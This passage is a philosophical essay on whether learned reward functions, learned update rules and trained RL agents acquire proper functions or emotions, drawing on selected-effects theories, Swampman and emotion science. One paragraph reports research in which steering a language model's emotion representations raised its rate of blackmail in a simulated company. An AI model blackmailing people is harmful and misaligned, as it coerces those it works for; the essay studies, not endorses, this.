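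On this view, most of the agents in the nested systems have goals, and intrinsic reward is the feedback for those that learn from it. An agent keeps its goals after training ends and θ stops changing, because its actions still result from that learning. A network trained by supervised learning to imitate the agent exactly would have no goals. The two-action agent in the worked example would have none either, because it makes a single choice and so can't affect what situation it faces next.

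The outer loop can produce goals as well. Pappalardo and colleagues trained their reward function as a reinforcement learning agent whose outputs are the rewards for another agent, the learner. Those outputs change what the learner does, and so what the reward function observes next. By Butlin's criterion, the reward function has the goal of a high task score for the learner, while the learner's goal is intrinsic reward. Neither Butlin nor Pappalardo draws this conclusion, and it is slightly odd, since most people would look for emotions in the agent that acts and not in the function that rewards it.

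### Functions from any feedback that stabilises

Nicholas Shea, another philosopher of mental representation, has the most permissive of these accounts, but he doesn't treat every effect that helps a thing persist as its function. A leak in a gas hose may persist because the gas poisons anyone who comes to repair it, but poisoning people isn't the leak's function. As Butlin explains, Shea lists the processes that can give something a function, chiefly natural selection and learning from feedback. He includes these because they are how complex systems in nature come to produce outcomes robustly, meaning in varied circumstances. He calls the resulting functions task functions.

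An outer loop fits Butlin's general description of such a process fairly well. It has features that can change (the reward network or update rule), an environment (the agents and their worlds), outputs that affect that environment (rewards or learning targets), and feedback that determines which features stay (the agents' scores). A meta-gradient never tries out rival versions, but this account doesn't require it to. The 2020 reward also produced its outcome robustly, since it steered agents towards the right objects even after Zheng and colleagues reversed the agents' controls. DiscoRL's rule worked in games it had never been trained on, though Gaspard's results with small networks suggest limits. The reward and the rule probably both have task functions, as does whatever a single agent reliably learns to do.

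However, an agent does not need an outer loop to acquire functions. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) recommends Shea's theory for language models, because theories that rely only on evolution are hard to apply to systems that did not evolve. On Shea's view, as the paper describes it, if chance assembled a perfect replica of a person in a swamp, the replica's internal states would represent nothing definite at first, but could come to have definite content as it learned from feedback. An agent that starts with random parameters and learns from a hand-written reward could similarly acquire functions within a single life.

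Saying which function a state has is often harder than saying that it has one. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, warns against inferring what a state represents from a resemblance alone. In one experiment he discusses, colour words produced internal states in language models, and the similarities among those states partly matched the similarities among the colours themselves. The match could be a coincidence, or the states might correspond to some other structure that itself corresponds to the colours, and that other structure might be what explains the system's success. A resemblance helps to determine what a state represents only if the system succeeds because it uses that resemblance.

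The evidence about learned update rules varies in the same respect. For Learned Policy Gradient, Oh and colleagues showed only that the predictions contain information about value. For DiscoRL, they cut the predictions off from the updates, which showed that the rule uses the predictions but not what it uses them to track. Someone who thinks that a learned state is supposed to signal danger would need evidence both that the state carries information about danger and that the system uses the state.

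### Do the functions come from the designers?

Engineers built all these systems for their own purposes, so one might think that any functions inside them come from those purposes, as a screwdriver's function does, and that the training history is irrelevant.

Garson holds that functions never depend on what anyone currently wants, even when minds took part in the selection, as in mate choice or animal breeding. If breeders favoured dogs with some trait, their preferences help explain why the trait spread, but its function now depends on that history. The same could be true of a reward function that spread because it raised a score somebody chose.

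The objection also has trouble with unplanned details. No one intended the learned reward in Non-stationary ABC to turn negative shortly before the objects' values swapped, or decided what DiscoRL's predictions should be about. If these features have functions, the functions can't come from a specific intention. A defender of the objection could draw on Millikan's derived functions and reply that a general intention is enough, because the engineers wanted whatever reward or rule would work, and these features are part of what worked. On this view, the engineers' purpose sets a general aim and training fills in the specifics.

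When training rewards something slightly different from what the engineers want, it matters whether function comes from the designers or from training. Luo and Li suggest that pairs of agents in their navigation task learned to get close to their goals without both reaching them. If function comes from the designers, that behaviour is a failure, because they wanted the agents to arrive. If it comes from training, the habit of stopping short may be working as it should. I know of no principled way to settle this within the theory of function.

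 The training account does have one advantage, which is that it explains why the habit exists at all.

### Is selection the wrong basis for function?

García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2024), in *Biological functions are causes, not effects*, reject the idea that a history of selection gives traits their functions. They argue that natural selection is a passive filter, which lets some traits through to the next generation and blocks others but does no physical work. Organisms must already be working, and producing more offspring than will survive, before there is anything to filter. Selection therefore presupposes traits that function and can't make them functional. Explaining a heart's function by the selection of earlier hearts only moves the question back, because those hearts also had to pump, and so on without end.

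They extend the objection to Garson's account. An infant brain grows more connections than it will keep, and an immune system makes a vast range of antibodies before it discards most of them. Some process has to produce the surplus that both need. In a related argument from developmental biology, Rama concludes that a trait's function drives selection, so there is "no selection without function".

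García-Valdecasas and Deacon would instead define function by what an organism is doing now. Living things tend to break down, and they survive by working against that tendency. For instance, the function of the metabolic work that keeps a mammal warm can be measured against how fast its body loses heat. Organisational accounts, such as those of Moreno and Mossio and of Christensen and Bickhard, likewise define a part's function by what it now contributes to a system that maintains itself.

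The regress is less serious because the first hearts needed only a useful effect, not a function. A selected-effects theorist can say that pumping became the heart's function only after it had helped hearts to spread. The theories may also be about different things. Garson, following Neander, separates what a part is supposed to do from what it merely does or makes possible, and claims to explain only what it is supposed to do. Malfunction is also still a problem for an account based on present work. García-Valdecasas and Deacon say a theory of function should explain it, but they leave much of that task for later.

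Their objection about benefit is stronger. They argue that selection preserves a trait because the trait was already benefiting the organism or its lineage. It is hard to say what the benefit would be for a trained agent, since the computer runs equally well whatever the score. On this account none of the three items has a function, and a longer or more lifelike training history would not change that.

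The table sets out the verdicts, several of which extend theories to cases that their authors did not consider.

| Account | What a function requires | Learned reward function | Learned update rule | What one agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neander and Millikan, direct functions | More copies than rivals, because of an effect | Yes if evolved among rivals, no if shaped by meta-gradient | Same as for rewards | No |
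| Millikan, derived functions | A producer that already has a function | Yes, if functions pass down from the engineers | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, from an evolved reward or the engineers |
| Garson | Outlasting or outcopying others that share resources | Yes if evolved among rivals, doubtful if shaped by meta-gradient | Same as for rewards | Yes for habits of action, uncertain for internal signals |
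| Dretske | Learning that recruits a state for what it indicates | Only if the outer loop counts as learning | Only if the outer loop counts as learning | Yes, if the state guides action |
| Shea | Feedback that stabilises a feature with a robust outcome | Probably | Probably | Yes, if learning succeeds |
| García-Valdecasas and Deacon | Present work that keeps an organism going | No | No | No |

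## Is the right history needed for emotion, and is it enough?

Even if one of the more permissive theories is right and a learned reward function does have a proper function, that is not enough to make it an emotion or part of one, because the function has to be the kind that emotions have. A heart has a proper function, with far more selection behind it than any trained network, but it is not an emotion.

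On the evolutionary accounts, an emotion deals with a recurrent kind of situation that matters to the animal. Natural selection kept fear only because fearful animals left more descendants, but we still say that fear is for dealing with danger, since that is how it helped. Likewise, the outer loop kept a learned reward only because it raised a score, but if it did so by steering agents away from a bad object, then the reward is for steering them away from it.

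Random ABC, the room with three objects, even meets most of Cosmides and Tooby's conditions for the evolution of an emotion. Object B appeared in every life, the agent could always recognise it, and the agent lost points for touching it. But nothing in the room requires many programs to act together. The agent has no hunger to suppress or hearing to sharpen, so a reward that discourages one kind of move has nothing to coordinate.

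### What the aversion to B detects

The philosopher Jesse Prinz defines emotion without relying on coordination. In *Gut Reactions* (2004), he argues that an emotion is a perception of changes in one's own body, such as a racing heart, or of brain activity that mimics them. Such a perception is fear, and not just a reading of one's pulse, because of what it represents. Prinz adapts Dretske's idea that a state represents whatever it has the function of detecting, so an emotion represents what it was set up to respond to. For emotions, this is what the psychologist Richard Lazarus called a core relational theme, a relation between a creature and its surroundings that bears on the creature's wellbeing, such as danger for fear and loss for sadness.

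The words "set up" imply a history, but either evolution or learning can do the setting up. Prinz thinks that people can retune inherited bodily responses to new themes, as when a mixture that includes anger and fear becomes jealousy by being tuned to infidelity. His account therefore requires a history, but not always one of natural selection, so an outer loop might supply it.

It is hard to say what the learned reward in Random ABC was set up to respond to. It might be B itself, or anything that takes points away. B was the only object that was never worth touching, so a network that recognised only B would have scored as well as one that recognised bad objects in general. Danger is a poor candidate because nothing in the room could damage the agent. Loss fits slightly better, since touching B takes points away, but sadness responds to a loss that has already happened, and the reward discourages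 a future one.

Researchers could separate these possibilities by training a reward function with many harmful objects that look different but behave alike, for instance by moving towards the agent, and then introducing a new object that behaves the same way. If the reward discouraged contact with the new object from the start, it would be detecting something closer to a theme. Zheng and colleagues changed the agent's controls in their transfer tests but never the objects.

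Prinz's account also requires the perception of a body, but the reward network receives only a record of what the agent saw and did and the rewards it got. Prinz adds that each emotion includes an inner reinforcer, which makes the emotion positive or negative by leading us to seek more or less of a situation. The learned reward closely resembles this reinforcer, so on his account it might supply what makes an emotion negative without supplying the emotion itself.

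### Tame foxes

A core relational theme concerns the creature's own wellbeing, but the score used to select rewards and learning rules reflects the aims of whoever chose it. Selective breeding is a good test of whether this difference matters, because breeders also choose what to select for.

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes from fur farms for friendliness to people. His colleague Lyudmila Trut described the experiment in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999). Once a month, an experimenter offered each pup food by hand while trying to stroke it. When the foxes reached sexual maturity, the team graded them by whether they fled or bit, tolerated handling, or sought it out. The team usually bred only 4 or 5 per cent of the males and about 20 per cent of the females. After ten generations, 18 per cent of the pups were in the top grade, which whimpered for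 attention and licked the experimenters. After twenty generations, 35 per cent were. The breeding also delayed fear, which ordinary farmed pups first show at about six weeks and the tame ones at nine weeks or later.

A tame fox that bolts at a sudden bang is afraid. People bred foxes for calmness, which partly determines when its fear begins, but it is still fear. So a state is not disqualified from being an emotion just because a person chose the selection criterion.

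The fox case may not carry over to learned rewards. Belyaev and Trut changed the timing and triggers of a fear response that had already evolved in the wild, whereas the outer loop starts from random numbers and has no earlier fear to adjust. A closer parallel would be an emotion that breeders had created from nothing, but the foxes' friendliness probably draws on the way pups behave towards their mothers.

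Suppose, as a closer parallel, that breeders start with an animal that fears nothing and, over thousands of generations, keep only those that avoid electric fences. Eventually the animals develop a state that makes their hearts race, narrows their attention and drives them away from fences. The breeders then release them into a landscape full of dangerous fences, where natural selection maintains the state. Nothing inside the animals changes after the release, so it is more plausible that the state was already fear than that it became fear some time later. Anyone who thinks that only natural selection can make a state an emotion has to accept the less plausible view.

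The imagined animals still have something that the agent in Random ABC lacks, which is a body that a fence can injure.

### Something to lose

As García-Valdecasas and Deacon's objection about benefit suggests, it is unclear what an agent gains for itself by avoiding B. It is reset after a fixed number of episodes, however many points it earns. Natural selection doesn't reliably favour an animal's happiness either, since a nervous rabbit may have a more miserable life than a calm one and leave more young. But a rabbit that fails to flee gets eaten, so its fear protects its own life, even though selection kept the fear for its effect on reproduction.

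Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, argues that a system has affect of its own only if it has a stake of this sort. The argument draws on a 2019 proposal by the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio. They suggested that machines that had to keep their own vulnerable bodies within safe limits would have states that mattered to them in a way that goals set from outside do not.

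Zare distinguishes a variable that regulates a system from a description of such a variable. A language model may ignore a statement in its input that the battery is low, or a later statement may contradict it, but a flat battery still stops the machine. Zare allows that a loop made of text could qualify as regulating a system if the system could not opt out of it and depended on it to keep running. The learned reward meets only the first condition. An agent cannot ignore it, because it changes θ regardless, but it has no effect on whether the agent keeps running.

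Homeostatic reinforcement learning tries to build the stake into the reward. If D is the drive from the earlier example of a meal, the reward at each step is r = D_t − D_{t+1}. The discounted sum of these rewards simplifies to

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …).

The agent can't change the starting drive, D₀, so it can raise the total only by keeping later drives low. Suppose the drive starts at 6, a meal reduces it to 1, where it stays, and γ is 0.9. Eating immediately gives a total of 6 − 0.1 × 10 = 5. Waiting one step gives 6 − 0.1 × (6 + 9) = 4.5. So an agent that maximises this reward also looks after its body.

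However, the equation doesn't explain why one state of the body is ideal. For an animal, straying too far from that state is fatal. In a program, an engineer chooses the ideal energy level, and nothing happens when the energy reaches zero unless another rule ends the run. Kanagawa and Doya wrote such a rule, so their agents came closer to having a stake in their own survival. By Hamidi and Deacon's standard, this stake is still only simulated, and they add that even a real one would not be enough to explain human agency.

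If emotion depends on having a stake, it may not require a history. Zare says that existing robots built around homeostatic drives have grounded affect without a history, and doesn't mention evolution in the conditions for affect or for emotional character. Zare does require a history for character, but it is the individual's own. Past events have to change how a system evaluates things and acts, which a stored log of old conversations may not do. By that standard, an agent in Random ABC has some history, since each encounter with an object can alter θ, but the reset erases it after 50 episodes.

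### Swampman

Some writers on AI treat its lack of an evolutionary past as one reason among several for caution about attributing emotions to it. *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* (2025) lists organic bodies, evolved nervous systems and subjective feeling as things that artificial systems lack, and concludes that we can talk about emotion in AI without claiming that a system literally feels fear. The list doesn't show how much each item matters. To isolate the role of evolution, we need to consider a creature with an organic body and a working nervous system that did not evolve.

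In *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987), the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stood nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, walks home and seems to recognise Davidson's friends and write philosophy articles. Davidson argued that Swampman can't recognise anyone, because it has never met anyone, and can't mean anything by its words, because it never learned them.

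Davidson used Swampman to discuss thought and meaning, but the case also applies to emotion. Suppose Swampman meets a bear. His heart pounds, he stops thinking about anything else, and he looks for a tree to climb. Most people would say that he is frightened, although his state has no history of any kind. If they are right, emotion does not require a history.

Historical theorists have several replies. Millikan accepts the odd conclusion. In *On Swampkinds* (1996), she argues that members of a natural kind such as the human species resemble one another because they share a history, which is why studying some of them can teach us about the rest. Swampman resembles us by accident, so he does not belong to the kind. Dretske goes further and accepts that Swampman would have no conscious experiences.

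Papineau replies that the swampman case is irrelevant. In his view, a theory that identifies mental states with historical ones is like the theory that water is H₂O. We can imagine a liquid that looks like water but has a different composition, and this is no evidence about what actual water is. Since swampmen don't exist, a theory of actual minds need not agree with our intuitions about swampmen.

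Butlin agrees that Swampman would not immediately be an agent, but his argument doesn't rest on intuitions about the case. A theory that considers only what happens inside a system when it acts can't easily distinguish AlexNet from DQN, since neither does much reasoning before it produces an output. Butlin therefore looks at how each learned.

Papineau's reply is less convincing for machines, because software makes near-swampmen easy to produce. In Kanagawa and Doya's simulation, an agent's reward function consists of two or three numbers. An engineer could type in the numbers that evolved after 300 generations without knowing that they had evolved. The two reward functions would be identical, but on the traditional theory only the evolved one would have a function by selection. A theory of emotion that includes machines has to cover such cases, and it seems strange to attribute a primitive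 emotion to one agent but not to its exact double.

Someone persuaded by the Swampman case can still keep part of the history requirement. If Swampman panics at a harmless log, we want to say that his fear has misfired, but this is hard to say without a past that settles what his fear is supposed to do. The obvious alternative is to appeal to his present interests. Zare reaches a similar problem by contrasting emotion with belief. A belief is accurate if it matches the world, but an emotion can only be appropriate, and the pattern of a system's internal states does not determine which responses are appropriate. On this middle view, Swampman can be afraid without a history, but his fear may need one to have a standard that it can fail to meet.

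### Four properties of emotion states

If history is not required, something else has to separate emotions from other states. Anderson and Adolphs (2014), in *A Framework for Studying Emotions Across Phylogeny*, give criteria that a researcher can apply to an animal without knowing its ancestry. They define an emotion as a central nervous system state, triggered by particular stimuli, that causes behaviour and changes in the body and thinking. Conscious feeling is not part of the definition. They ask how we could tell whether Martians had emotions, and propose looking for four properties, which they call "emotion primitives". They expect to find these properties in animals whose states are not homologous to human fear or anger.

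Their first property is scalability, which means that emotions come in degrees and an increase can change the kind of behaviour. A mouse may freeze when a predator is far off and run when it is close, and an octopus moves from camouflage to squirting ink. The learned reward also comes in degrees, and a larger reward changes θ more. But a more negative reward only makes the same moves less likely, and does not switch the agent to a different response. The life that Zheng and colleagues plotted had only one value for B, so it does not show whether a worse B would have led to a stronger reward.

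The learned reward does better on valence, the property of being positive or negative. Anderson and Adolphs connect valence to Darwin's observation that opposite emotions produce opposite behaviour. The simplest example is approach and withdrawal. The learned reward led agents towards A and C and away from B.

Persistence is a bigger problem. Flies that have received repeated puffs of air stay unusually active after the puffs stop, which a simple reflex would not explain. The learned reward, by contrast, is a single number at each step. The change in θ and the reward network's memory do last, but these are forms of learning, and a rat that has learned to avoid a corner isn't afraid the whole time it stays away. Touching any object in Random ABC also ended the episode, so the agent had no time afterwards in which it could show a lingering state.

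Generalisation, the last property, means that a state produced by one event affects responses to others. After experimenters shook honeybees vigorously, the bees responded to ambiguous smells as though they expected something bad. Many different stimuli can also cause the same emotion, and the emotion affects hormones, heart rate, attention and memory all at once. The learned reward affects the agent only through the update to θ. It worked for agents with different controls, but that shows generalisation across bodies, not across situations as in the bees. Researchers could easily run a version of the bee experiment by letting one agent touch B and another touch C, then comparing how readily each approaches an unfamiliar object.

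The learned reward therefore has valence and is partly scalable, but it fails the more basic condition of being a central state that causes responses, because it changes only later behaviour. The imaginary forager's warning signal comes much closer to meeting these conditions, and holding it at zero is the sort of test Anderson and Adolphs recommend. In one experiment they cite, briefly activating a small group of neurons made male flies sing their courtship song for minutes.

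According to the Simons Foundation's *rediscovering emotion in the brain* (2018), scientists have measured scalability, persistence and generalisation in flies responding to a dark shadow overhead, so the state is more than a reflex. *Animal emotion*, a review, calls definitions based on such features prescriptive, because researchers choose features of human emotion and define the word by them. A state that meets such a definition has important features of emotion, but critics can still dispute whether those are the right features.

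Adolphs (2026), in *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression*, revises the list by adding priority over behaviour, meaning that an emotion can take control faster than deliberate planning could, as when a tiger charges and there is no time to think. He also stresses that the brain compresses many kinds of input into a simple central representation, such as one of threat, which then coordinates many kinds of output. Some of these features fit the forager, which abandons its route when the warning signal rises.

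He describes emotions as evolved states that control behaviour at a level between reflexes and deliberate action, and he thinks they arose when brains could pick out what related challenges had in common. But he also says that an engineer would build the same features into an artificial system so that its emotions could serve their function. On this approach, evolution explains why animals have emotions but isn't required for having them. He expects many intermediate cases and thinks that where to draw the line may be a matter of convention.

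Adolphs also doubts that the brain's reward system, which many regard as the natural counterpart of reward in machines, is an emotion, because it is involved in all kinds of learning and motivation and the behaviour it produces is less stereotyped than emotional behaviour usually is. He thinks it contributes to positive emotions mainly by helping animals learn which new cues go with them. A learned reward function has a similarly general role. Rolls ties emotion much more closely to reward, but he too identifies the emotion with the state that the reward elicits, and a learned reward function only specifies the reward.

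### The same test for artificial systems

Two recent discussions of artificial emotion leave out origins in similar ways. *Synthetic emotions and consciousness* (2025) sets out eight architectural criteria for emotion-like control and excludes mimicry, such as a variable arbitrarily named "fear". The criteria are meant as a minimum, not a full account of human emotion.

Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, require an emotion to interpret a situation in a way that depends on context, and then to reorganise attention, decision speed and motivation in response. They state that the physical basis need not be biological, and give the example of a group under threat, whose attention narrows and whose decisions speed up until the threat has passed. A newly formed crowd has no evolutionary history as a crowd, though its members do.

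Goldenberg and Gross apply this test to Anthropic's research on its language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which found 171 internal representations of emotion concepts. In a simulated company, strengthening the representation of desperation while suppressing that of calm raised the model's rate of blackmail from 22 to 72 per cent, and steering the other way reduced it to zero. Goldenberg and Gross still conclude that these representations are not emotions in the functional sense, because they change the output without reorganising the processing that produces it. They don't mention the model's lack of ancestors.

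This experiment shows more immediate control than any experiment on the learned rewards. But the language model's representations have another weakness in their history. Zare points out that human writing already contains the relations among fear, anger and joy, so a model that learns to predict text may pick them up without having any affect of its own. Evidence of affect would need to show that the system's states track what has happened to the system itself. The agents in nested systems have an advantage here because they weren't trained on descriptions of fear. Any warning signal that appeared in such an agent would come from the consequences of its own actions and those of earlier agents.

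### Emotions without inherited programs

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett rejects the assumption, shared by the evolutionary accounts and many functional ones, that each emotion has its own innate mechanism. According to *Using the theory of constructed emotion*, researchers have found no distinctive pattern in the brain, face or body for any particular emotion, and on Barrett's theory they may never find one. Her theory treats an emotion as the brain's best guess about what is going on, based on signals from inside the body, past experience and the social setting. *Putting Emotional Memories in Context* describes the ingredients as sensations from the world and the body, and concepts that a person has learned from their own life or from other people.

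If Barrett is right, natural selection did not supply a program for fear, and a learned reward or update rule is the wrong place to look for emotion. The inherited layer could at most provide something like core affect, a general sense of how pleasant and how aroused one's state is. History still matters in this theory, but the relevant history is the individual's development rather than the species' evolution, because people acquire emotion concepts over their lives and from their culture.

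Barrett's theory also changes what would count as evidence of emotion. Goldenberg and Gross cite the same research to argue that human fear varies from one occasion to the next, so a language model with one consistent representation of fear seems to have learned a concept rather than to be in a state of fear. By this reasoning, a warning signal that rose in exactly the same way near every harmful object would make the forager less like a frightened person.

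Adolphs thinks the theory describes emotion concepts, which depend on the cortex, rather than emotion states, which depend on older structures beneath it. He cites the patient S.M., whose amygdala was destroyed on both sides of her brain. She could say what fear is and what causes it, but she did not learn to fear a signal that came before something unpleasant, and she handled snakes and spiders without apparent fear. Rolls objects that the theory relies too heavily on signals from the body and gives no central place to rewards and punishers. *The Theory of Constructed Emotion* replies to a distinction similar to Adolphs's. It denies that emotion splits neatly into objective bodily states and the feelings that arise from them, and says this division misrepresents the theory.

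If Adolphs is right, a researcher testing a nested system's agents for emotion should look for a central state that many kinds of threat can trigger and that quickly takes control of behaviour. It makes little difference whether η or θ produced that state. On Barrett's theory, an agent would need a body whose condition it had to predict and manage, and categories learned in its own lifetime, probably with the help of other agents. The 2020 agents had no bodily condition to manage and never interacted with one another.
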